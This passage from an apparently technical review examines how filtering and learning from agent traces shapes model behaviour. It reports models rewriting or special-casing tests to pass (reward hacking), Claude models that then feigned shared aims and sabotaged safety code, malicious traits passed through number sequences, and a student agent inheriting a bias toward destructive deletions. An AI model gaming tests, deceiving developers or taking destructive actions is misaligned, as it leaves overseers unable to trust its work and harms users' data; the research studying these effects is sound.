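Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error. Under Russo's odds rule, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of one behaviour against another by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Suppose a model rewrites the test in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass half the time. The ratio of cheating's acceptance rate to honest work's is 2, and after ten rounds cheating makes up about 91% of attempts. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1.11, and cheating would still make up less than 3% of attempts after ten rounds.

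By contrast, a wrong program that passes three weak tests does so no more reliably than a correct one, so the ratio of their pass rates is one and neither gains on the other. This is why the line in Zhang's experiment is flat. The same reasoning may explain why the share of wrong patches in SWE-Gym stayed roughly constant during training on the audited tasks. The new tests would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the tasks they covered.

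A cheat is also easier to learn if it works on every problem. In Countdown-Code, every problem rewards the same edit to the test file, so practice on one problem carries over to the next. Natural false positives, by contrast, are specific to their tasks. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different.

A behaviour's starting frequency matters because training can't reinforce something that never occurs. Most of the models in Countdown-Code didn't find the cheat on their own, but about 190 examples were enough for some to start producing it. Egashira and colleagues found that rare behaviours at odds with the real task usually died out, whereas the cheat in Countdown-Code was rare, never solved the problem, and still became dominant. One possible reason is that the cheat sometimes passed when every honest attempt failed. When only one of eight attempts passes,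 it receives an advantage of about 2.6, twice what each pass receives when three succeed.

The effect of validator errors also depends on the model, and nobody can yet predict how. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that pretraining or later training protected Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't test this. Zhang's models were smaller and worked on shorter tasks than the models that cheated most in Countdown-Code, so the flat result may not hold for agents that can edit files over many steps.

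A model that learns to cheat may also learn other bad behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues report that in Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, Claude models that had learned to hack coding benchmarks later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Zhang points out that an honest program with a bug doesn't mean the same thing as a cheat, so it may not have the same effect, but the leaky-suite experiment didn't test this.

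### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compared honest mistakes with cheats while holding everything else fixed. A developer could make this comparison with coding tasks that have two validators, an ordinary one to filter for successes and a much stricter one for measurement. The same teacher would attempt every task, and the stricter validator would sort the traces that passed the ordinary one into true successes, honest mistakes and cheats.

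The developer would then build training sets in which 0, 1, 5 or 20% of the traces were honest mistakes, and matching sets with the same percentages of cheats. Each bad trace would replace a good trace for the same task, to keep task difficulty the same. Every mixture would come in a small and a large version. For example, comparing a set with 100 cheats among 2,000 traces to one with 100 among 10,000 would show whether the number or the share of cheats matters, provided the students trained for the same number of steps.

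The developer would train several student models from different families on each set, repeating each run. It would test them with the stricter validator after fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning with the ordinary validator. The second test is essential because the models in Countdown-Code showed almost no cheating before reinforcement learning. Some test tasks should offer new ways to cheat, to see whether the cheating generalises.

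If honest mistakes were harmless at a rate of 20% while cheats did damage at 1%, developers could tolerate imperfect tests and focus on finding cheats. If honest mistakes also increased during reinforcement learning in larger models, developers would need to improve a success filter's tests before adding more data.

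## Whether failed traces improve training

A success filter can discard most of the data a developer has paid to collect, as it did with SWE-smith, where 61% of traces failed. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that filtering can remove examples of failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs that could teach a student model to diagnose problems and recover from them. Developers can use failed traces by training on their good steps, by pairing them with a task they did accomplish, or by training the model to make them less likely. Each approach has beaten success-only training in some experiments, though often with more training data.

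### Masking the mistakes

JetBrains Research developed Step Rejection Fine-Tuning to train models on failed traces without teaching them the mistakes. Its researchers checked 20 traces by hand and found that mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps in failed traces. They used Claude 4 Sonnet as a critic to label the steps in thousands of traces. The critic first works out the shortest correct route to a fix. It then labels each step as good, harmful or unnecessary, without access to whether the trace passed. Labelling 5,000 failed traces cost $660.

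Fine-tuning then weights each token's term in the loss, the sum that training minimises, by 0 if the token is in a harmful step and by 1 otherwise. Harmful steps stay in the context, so if the teacher breaks a file and then repairs it, the student is trained to repair the file but not to break it.

The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 30.9% after training on 5,000 successful traces. Adding 5,000 failed traces without masking lowered the score to 28.5%. With the harmful steps masked, the score was 32.2%, which is 3.7 points higher than without masking but only 1.3 points higher than success-only training, which used half as many traces. Both the masked and the success-only student solved 45.8% of tasks at least once in seven attempts, so the masked failures seem to have made the student more consistent without enabling it to solve more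 tasks.

A margin of 1.3 points is fragile, because changing only the random seed moved a model's score by about 1.1 points on average. The critic was also weak, catching just 28% of the steps that humans had labelled harmful, and humans disagreed with about 40% of its harmful labels. *FailForge* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors in large codebases, where a wrong decision may matter only many steps later and the tests check only the final result. When the researchers also masked supposedly harmful steps in the successful traces, the score fell to 29.4%, lower than with success-only training.

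The failed traces were useful even without a critic. Training on 5,000 of them alone, with nothing masked, gave an average score of 28.5% over three training runs. The improvement was about 90% of what the successful traces produced. The failures evidently also contained much of what the student needed to learn, such as how to search a codebase and use the editing tools. Masking raised the average to 29.7% over two runs. These repeated runs are stronger evidence that masking beats plain imitation of failures than that it beats training only on successes.

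The SWE-smith collection contains about 9,750 successful traces, so the researchers could have nearly doubled the success-only training set instead of adding failures. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 5,000 masked failures improve the model more than another 4,750 successes would.

Masking also removes the bad action without supplying a better one, so the student gets no guidance where it most needs it. *Motif 3* (2026) tries to provide that guidance when training a language model. It uses a preliminary model to find the decisions in failed traces that tend to go wrong, generates similar situations, and trains the final model on corrected actions.

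### Giving a failed trace a new task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier below a certain price. The agent checks seven suppliers and picks one that costs slightly too much. The trace fails, but it would be a good response if the user had asked for a comparison of the seven suppliers. Robotics researchers have used this idea, called hindsight experience replay, since 2017. When a robot misses its target, its attempt is still an example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

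*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies hindsight relabelling to language model agents, keeping the actions in a failed trace and changing only the request. The system discards traces with serious reasoning errors and lists what the agent achieved in the others, using only facts that appear in the trace. GPT-4o-mini then writes a request that the trace would satisfy, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct independently judges whether it does. If Qwen rejects the match, the system tries again, up to three attempts in total. For 3,000 failed traces from WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, the process cost $2.98 and produced 2,144 new examples.

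Using failed traces relabelled with new requests raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over success-only fine-tuning, across four models and two benchmarks. On new WebArena tasks, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.8% after training on successes and 26.5% with the relabelled failures. Training on the 3,000 failures with their original requests gave only 13.9%, so the new requests made a large difference.

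However, accurate relabelling accounted for only part of the gain. The developer had only 500 successful WebArena traces, so relabelling made the training set about five times as large. Even pairing the failures with random requests gave a score of 20.4%, 2.6 points above success-only training. The full method also included preference training, in which a model learns to favour one example over another. Without it, the score was 24.0%.

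Relabelling brings back the validator problem, because someone has to check that the trace accomplishes the new task. The original task has hidden tests, but a task that a model has just invented does not. If the new label is wrong, the student learns to treat incomplete work as finished, as it would from a false positive. Human annotators judged 2.9% of Ding's accepted labels invalid. Without the confidence threshold for accepting a label, that share rose to 15.0% and the student's score fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. But a strict threshold also rejects valid labels, and annotators considered 38.7% of a sample of rejected labels valid.

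*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong label from ALFWorld, the simulated household. An agent took a tomato to the fridge and cooled it but never put it inside. The relabelling model described the result as "put a cool tomato in fridge". A student model trained on this trace could learn to stop one step too early. The researchers checked 200 labels and found that 20 were wrong.

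Hindsight Supervised Learning relabels traces while the student is still training. The student attempts tasks, and a larger model lists every goal each trace achieved, even if the original task succeeded. The method pairs each new goal with the part of the trace that leads up to it and masks actions that did not contribute. The student trains on these examples together with expert demonstrations. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, this raised its success rate from 78.4% with demonstrations alone to 97.8%. A student that instead trained on its own successes reached 76.9%. The gain was smaller on WebShop, a simulated shop where each trace can achieve only one goal. The average score there rose from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

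The failures do not explain all of this improvement. When Li and colleagues relabelled only failed traces, and only with the last goal achieved, the student scored 70.2% in unfamiliar rooms, worse than with demonstrations alone. The same restricted method helped when the student had only 800 demonstrations, raising its score from 55.2% to 67.9%. Failures were useful when good examples were scarce, but much of the full method's advantage came from extra goals achieved along the way, including in successful traces.

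Relabelling can also recreate the bias towards easy tasks. An agent that fails to put two objects somewhere has often managed to put one there. In Li and colleagues' relabelled data, one-object tasks were about twice as common as two-object tasks, although the expert demonstrations contained similar numbers of each. A relabelled trace teaches the agent something it can already do by accident, which may not help much with the task it failed.

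### Making failures less probable

Reinforcement learning uses failures without repairing or relabelling them, by making them less likely and successes more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. One version learned only from its correct answers and the other only from its wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, which measures accuracy, and at least once in 256 attempts, which also reflects the diversity of its solutions.

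| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

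On MATH, training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO's accuracy and did not reduce diversity. Training on correct answers alone was also accurate, but the share of MATH problems that the model never solved in 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME differences are less certain because the contest has only 30 problems.

Lowering the probability of a step that led to failure can improve a model because that probability shifts to the alternatives. Suppose that at one step in an algebra problem, a model would factorise half the time, use the quadratic formula 30% of the time and complete the square 10% of the time. If factorising led to a wrong answer, training lowers its score and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. The formula's score therefore rises three times as much as the score for completing the square, and both methods remain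 available. If using the formula led to a correct answer, training on successes raises its score and lowers the scores of all the other methods, including completing the square, which might have worked just as well.

The same mechanism explains why failures alone are not enough for a weak model. Suppose training rules out one wrong answer that had a 10% probability and leaves the relative odds of the other answers unchanged. A pass rate of 60% rises to about 67%, but a pass rate of 2% rises only to 2.2%, because nearly all the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. The weak model would learn far more from a single correct answer. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. Positive-only and negative-only training were about equally effective in areas where a model was already strong, but positive-only training did better on logic tasks where the model was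 weak.

The difference may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, which had an average score of 13.1% before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 and −1 raised the score to 24.2%, their improved success-only method to 27.6%, and GRPO to 28.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lagged mostly because of problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. Dropping those problems helped much more than dropping the ones with only correct answers. GRPO ignores both kinds automatically, so it uses a failed answer only when it can compare it with a correct answer to the same problem.

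Xiong and colleagues also found a drawback to leaving failures out. Their success-only method learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied. Its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it, though by less than a point for either model.

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after several hundred steps of negative-only training, but not when they included correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics.

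Long agent traces are harder to learn from in this way, because lowering the probability of the whole trace penalises its good steps along with its mistakes. *Terminal-World* (2026) tried this in supervised fine-tuning of command-line agents and got worse results than when it left the failures out. Four other models reviewed 300 of the traces marked as failures and classified about 68% as having completed the task. If that is right, the training mostly taught the agent to avoid correct work. The kind of failure also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model more than random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

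### Imitating whole failures

The simplest way to use a failed trace is to train a model to imitate all of it, which usually works less well than imitating a success. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) gives the clearest comparison, using 19,000 correct traces and 19,000 wrong ones on the same questions. The model trained on wrong answers scored 5 to 10 points lower than the one trained on correct answers, but it still beat the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model by 31.67 points on the AIME 2024 contest. Long wrong solutions often contain sound methods that a model can learn, such as checking a result and trying another approach.

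In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found something similar for agents. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 16.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 2,500 failed traces from DeepSeek-V3.2. It scored 20.6% after training on 8,100 successful traces from DeepSeek, but only about 15.5% after training on 8,100 successful traces from Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger agent. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek inspecting files before changing them, which was as common in its failed traces as in its successful ones. A smaller student, with 8 billion parameters, benefited much less from the failed traces, scoring 3.5% with them and 10.5% with DeepSeek's successful ones.

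*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this pattern. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct solutions and the other on an equal number of wrong ones. After training on mathematics, the two versions usually did about equally well at mathematics, but the version trained on wrong solutions scored 12 points higher on average on tests of general reasoning. The researchers suggest that wrong solutions are more varied, which makes a model less likely to memorise a few templates.

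Many of the mathematics solutions labelled wrong may have been sound, which complicates that explanation. When the researchers had another model classify the errors in these solutions, it put 71% of them in a category called "Evaluation System", which appears to concern the grading and not the reasoning. In a second dataset, of general knowledge questions, only 23% had that label and logical errors were the largest group. With that dataset, the advantage of training on wrong solutions shrank to between one and two points on unfamiliar kinds of task. Wrong solutions may still help a model to generalise, but the 12-point gain is weak evidence that the errors themselves were responsible.

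### Failures in the context

A student model can learn from a trace that contains a mistake without learning to repeat it. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning keeps the mistake in the context but gives it zero weight in the loss. This matters because an agent also reads its own earlier mistakes as it works, and they can make its next decisions worse.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how failed actions in an agent's history affect its success, using Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld. The agent completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Difficult tasks lead to both more errors and less success, so this comparison alone does not show that the history did any harm. The researchers therefore paused attempts partway and inserted failed actions that left the simulated home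 unchanged. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length at the same points.

Inserting three failures lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, while inserting neutral text lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. Across all the tests, failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. The mistakes themselves therefore do some harm, but with three insertions most of the harm came from the extra length. Deleting one real failure from the history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, although this also shortened the history.

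Advice drawn from failures can cause similar trouble. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept a list of lessons from past tasks in its context. Removing the lessons about failures raised its WebShop reward from 0.335 to 0.391 out of 1. In one task, three such lessons kept the agent comparing products after it had found a suitable one. The paper's own system shows a lesson only when it detects a matching failure. In 200 cases, the researchers continued the same attempt with and without this help. The agent recovered 60.5% of the time with it and 33.5% without it.

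These experiments tested agents that had received no special training in using their own failures. *FC-SWE* (2026) provides that training through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. If the agent's first patch fails, it tries again with the failed patch and the test feedback in its context. In a control version, the second attempt during training started from the original issue alone. Compared with the control, training with the failure in context raised the share of failed first attempts that the agent later repaired from 12.6% to 19.0%, and its success rate on the first attempt from 40.4% to 41.7%. When the researchers also rewarded failed first attempts that were followed by a successful second one, training became less stable and the model did worse than without that reward.

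Agents should still avoid unnecessary errors. Wang and colleagues added a reward for the share of an agent's actions that the environment could carry out, which raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in ALFWorld from 31.2% to 41.2%. With this reward, the agent can also learn from tasks it never solves, because attempts with a smaller share of invalid actions still score higher.

Training on successful traces that contain more errors does not necessarily make a model better at recovering from them. Yang and colleagues compared the shortest and longest successful DeepSeek traces for the same tasks. The longer traces averaged 3.8 steps with errors, compared with 2.7 in the shorter ones. The larger student model scored 12.7% after training on the longer traces and 13.9% after training on the shorter ones. The difference is small, and the longer traces differed in other ways, but a developer who wants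 to teach recovery should choose traces for good repairs, not just for more errors.

### What a fair test would hold equal

A developer deciding whether to keep failures may want to know whether they add anything once they have been collected, or whether a failed trace is as useful as a successful one. The first question can be tested by training one student model on only the successes and another on all the traces. If 39% of attempts pass, as in the SWE-smith collection, 10,000 attempts would give both students 3,900 successes and the second student another 6,100 failures. Answering the second question requires equal numbers of training examples, and matching the 10,000 mixed traces with successes alone would take about 25,600 attempts.

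Both comparisons should give the students the same amount of computation. A student with fewer traces could train on them more times, so that it doesn't do worse merely because its training was shorter. The total should also include the computation used by the critic or relabelling model and by any extra attempts.

The developer should also match the number of tokens that count towards the loss. If failed traces are longer than successful ones, matching only the number of traces would give the failures more training text. Masked tokens do not directly train the student but still take computation to read, so the developer should report the total number of tokens processed as well.

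The training sets being compared should also cover the same tasks. Failures come disproportionately from hard tasks, so adding them exposes the student to tasks that a success filter removed entirely. The main comparison should use only tasks with at least one success and one failure. A separate comparison could add the tasks that the teacher never solved, after checking that their tests accept correct work.

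Each training set would need several runs with different random seeds, since the differences may be only a point or two. The developer should also measure success on a single attempt and across many. JetBrains Research found a gain only on single attempts, while the clearest benefit of wrong answers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments appeared with 256 attempts.

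## Whether a correct outcome makes a trace safe to learn from

The cheats in Countdown-Code reached the student because the validator wrongly accepted them. But a student can also learn bad habits from untampered traces that the validator correctly accepted, because it learns the teacher's reasoning and phrasing along with the result.

### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how training a model only on traces that ended in honest answers taught it to hack. The tasks were short coding problems with the tests visible in the prompt, and one test in each problem was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A model could pass that test only by special-casing it (writing code that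 returns the wrong answer for those inputs), which the researchers counted as a hack.

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini attempt the problems under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It hacked in 28% of its attempts. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem and kept one that another language model judged not to be a hack. They then read many of these traces and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining traces with the system prompt removed, a step they call re-contextualization.

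On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked more often than it had before training. A second copy, trained on honest traces with the system prompt left in place, hacked less often than before training. The increase therefore depended on removing the instruction that had shaped the reasoning, and the honest answers alone don't explain it.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports results for other OpenAI models trained on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces. After re-contextualized training, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hack rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more than a copy trained with the system prompt left in.

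A simple calculation shows how the same traces could push some models up and others down. Ignoring hacks that a model writes without thinking about the tests,

hack rate = share of attempts that consider gaming the tests × share of those that go through with it

Suppose a model considers gaming the tests in 10% of attempts and goes through with it in half of those, so it hacks in 5% of attempts. Training on the traces makes it consider gaming the tests more often but decide against it more often too. If it now considers it in 50% of attempts and goes through with it in 20% of those, its hack rate doubles to 10%. Another model already considers it in 90% of attempts and goes through with it in two thirds of those, so it hacks in 60%. Training can't make this model consider hacks much more often, but it can make it reject far more of them. If it also comes to go through with only 20% of the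 hacks it considers, its hack rate falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern of the results.

### What the reasoning taught

In half of the kept traces, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed that the test was wrong and considered adding a special condition to pass it, then returned the true minimum. Most traces were less suggestive. In a random sample of ten, ariana_azarbal judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

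Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who had suggested the experiment, argued in 2022 that reward is better understood as strengthening the computations that led to it than as a goal the model pursues. On this reading, the filter selected honest answers, but training also strengthened the thoughts that came before them, including thoughts about cheating. A developer would then need to reward good reasons as well as correct results.

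After training, the model wrote more of the suspicious reasoning, which is unsurprising because that reasoning was part of the text it learned to reproduce. This is weaker evidence for the further claim that training strengthens the hidden computations behind an answer. Training favours whatever change makes the text more likely, and that change may not strengthen the process that originally produced the text. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about how reward works in reinforcement learning.

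In the discussion of the post, critics also objected that if the filter removes the problems that most invite hacking, the remaining traces may discuss hacks mainly where hacking was impractical. Taking one honest trace from ten attempts at each problem doesn't eliminate this selection bias, but it does reduce it, because even a problem that draws a hack 80% of the time will yield at least one honest answer in ten attempts about 89% of the time.

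Another objection concerned the post's most striking comparison, in which re-contextualized training on honest traces produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The ordinary training kept the system prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to. When the prompt was removed in both cases, training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest traces.

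The dataset was also small, and the researchers found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Most importantly, they did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning. That control would show whether the visible reasoning caused the effect or the code itself also carried some trace of the prompt. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal suggested that both probably contributed, and that having a different model rewrite the reasoning could help separate them. ariana_azarbal also cited a similar experiment in which stricter filters on the reasoning reduced the unwanted behaviour but did not eliminate it.

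A 2026 ICML follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses the change of prompt. The model generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers with instructions that permit it. This made models less likely to learn four kinds of gaming, including special-casing wrong tests and overwriting the code that grades them. The effect reverses when the prompt change is reversed, so the difference between the generation and training prompts seems to matter more than anything peculiar to the 146 traces.

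### A preference passed on through numbers

If the code alone did carry part of the effect, it would be an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in April 2026.

In the main experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed anything that referred to the trait. The researchers trained a student on the remaining numbers, starting from the same model without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before training.

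*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, the share of answers naming owls rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, and the share naming whales from 0.6% to 48.1%. Cats rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points for owls and 30 for whales. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acquired a preference for owls but hardly any for the other animals.

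The same method can transfer more worrying traits. When a prompt made the teacher malicious, training on the teacher's number sequences raised the Qwen student's share of malicious answers from zero to 29.5%. The Llama student's share stayed below 1%.

These sequences would pass a correctness check, because a list of numbers in the requested format is a correct answer. Natural language can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from paraphrases that had passed strict checks for faithfulness to the original text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

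Subliminal learning mostly depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. Liu and colleagues had three models each generate 40,000 sequences under the owl prompt. Each student then trained on the 10,000 sequences from a given teacher that were most owl-like according to the student's own probabilities. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that named owls.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
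|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

In every column, the student learned most from numbers generated by its own model. This limits the problem, though a developer can't rely on it as a complete defence. It also distinguishes subliminal learning from ordinary imitation, since any capable student can copy reasoning it can read.

### How numbers could carry a trait

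Liu and colleagues measure the signal in each response by its preference gap:

preference gap = log p(response | trait prompt) − average log p(response | neutral prompts)

A positive gap means the model is more likely to write this response with the trait prompt than without it. A single response can have a negative gap, but the average over responses written under the trait prompt can't be negative. That average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is above zero whenever the prompt changes the responses at all.

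Suppose the average gap is 0.02, so a typical sequence is about 2% more likely with the prompt. For two distributions this close, the standard deviation of the gaps is about 0.2, ten times the average, so a single sequence has a positive gap only about 54% of the time. Over 10,000 sequences, the gaps add up to about 200, with a standard deviation of 20. Training on all the sequences therefore accumulates a signal that is almost undetectable when reading them one at a time.

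The training data fit this account. The gap of a single example correlated weakly with the change it caused in the student (between 0.05 and 0.27). When Liu and colleagues sorted examples into ten groups by their gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Adding a penalty that stopped the student from drifting in the direction of the trait reduced the Qwen student's preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and its malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, so the drift seems to be a cause of these behaviours and not just a side effect.

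Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe what changes inside the model. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers can add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They compute one for the teacher from the effect of its prompt:

teacher vector = average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

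Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of its new behaviour. The account also helps predict which traits transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the animal's vector directly did not make the model prefer that animal, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

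It also suggests why a shared starting model matters. The same vector makes a model talk about owls and slightly changes the numbers it picks. Other models share the concept of owls, but the effect on numbers is an accident of that model's weights. A student that starts with the same weights can reproduce the numbers by moving in the owl direction, but a similar move in a different model wouldn't be expected to produce them.

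Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether these accidental connections carry the signal. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the trait.

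The two groups disagree about the steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found one in students whose teacher had been steered directly, but not in students whose teacher had only received a prompt. The groups may disagree partly because Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector for the animal itself, not with the shift that the system prompt caused. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) partly supports the vector account in a model that handles both images and text. Its students moved in roughly the direction of the teacher's prompt, but only 26% of the way.

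Other researchers have looked for the signal in the text. One proposed explanation is that making certain number tokens more likely also makes certain animal tokens more likely. Blank and colleagues recount later work that found transfer without those linked tokens, and traced most of the signal to the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Removing one carrier of the signal may not be enough to stop the transfer. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), even with every number in the sequences fixed, an effect remained in whatever the teacher could still vary, although it changed direction.

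None of these accounts fully explains why transfer between models fails. Owl sequences from another model often had larger gaps under the student's scoring than sequences from the student's own model, yet the early drift that the other model's sequences caused usually faded or reversed.

### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether agents can pass on a dangerous habit through traces of safe tasks, not just a harmless animal preference through lists of numbers. They gave the teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a bias towards destructive actions by fine-tuning it on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as removing a spam account.

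The teacher then produced 400 short plans for safe tasks that did not call for deletion, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers dropped every trace that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words related to deletion, such as "remove", "wipe" and "clean". They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Unlike a success filter, this filter screened for unsafe content and did not check whether each plan would have worked.

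Dang and colleagues tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

Part of this difference came from the teacher's short format rather than from deletion. The teacher wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words with roughly one tool call, while the untrained model wrote about 65 words and made three or four calls. A student that learns to act without investigating first will sometimes pick a destructive action for that reason alone. Dang and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. This teacher's student is the format-matched control. Another control used a teacher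 trained on random harmless tasks.

The researchers also built an environment where the agents could look up information before acting and their tool calls took effect. The table compares the students in both tests.

| Model | Destructive action first, plan only (%) | Destructive action first, tools execute (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
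| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deletion-biased teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Once the agents could investigate, the controls no longer chose destructive actions much more often than the untrained model, but the biased teacher's student still did. The student destroyed something in 27.5 percentage points more episodes than the untrained model, and in about 23 points more than the format-matched control. The comparison with the format-matched control is the fairest measure of the inherited trait.

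The average of 35.5% comes from three training runs that varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. After the researchers removed a single overlooked trace and repeated the second run, its rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. The removed trace probably had not been suppressing the bias, so the change mostly reflects unstable training. The three runs are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

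Evidence from the other settings is weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials, against 16.2% for untrained Qwen. This suggests transfer between model families, but one of the three runs fell below the untrained rate, and there was no format-matched control for Qwen. In Llama, the random-task control raised the rate by 15.2 points, more than Qwen's total increase of 9.3 points. On a benchmark of real command-line tasks, a student inherited a preference for overly permissive file settings in only 2 of 26 tasks, in a single run.

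An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the bias. The Llama student did about as well as the untrained model on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It also nearly always obeyed instructions that explicitly forbade deletion, and the bias appeared only when the agent was free to choose.

### A signal that no single trace contains

A filter can add information to a dataset through what it removes. Suppose a teacher model that is biased toward deleting things answers 60 kinds of request, and the filter drops every answer that mentions deletion. The remaining answers come mostly from requests that rarely led the teacher to mention deletion. Each remaining answer is harmless, but the pattern of missing requests reflects the teacher's bias.

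In the deletion experiment, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's traces in the three runs, but less than 1% of the traces from either control teacher. After filtering, 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 requests remained. Across the three runs, the more traces the filter removed, the more destructive the student was.

This doesn't prove that the filter carried the bias. A teacher with a stronger bias would lose more traces and might also pass on more of the bias by another route. In eight of ten conditions, heavier filtering went with a higher student rate, which could easily be chance. In larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters), the filter kept most traces and the students still became more destructive. So heavy filtering isn't necessary for the transfer, though it may add to it.

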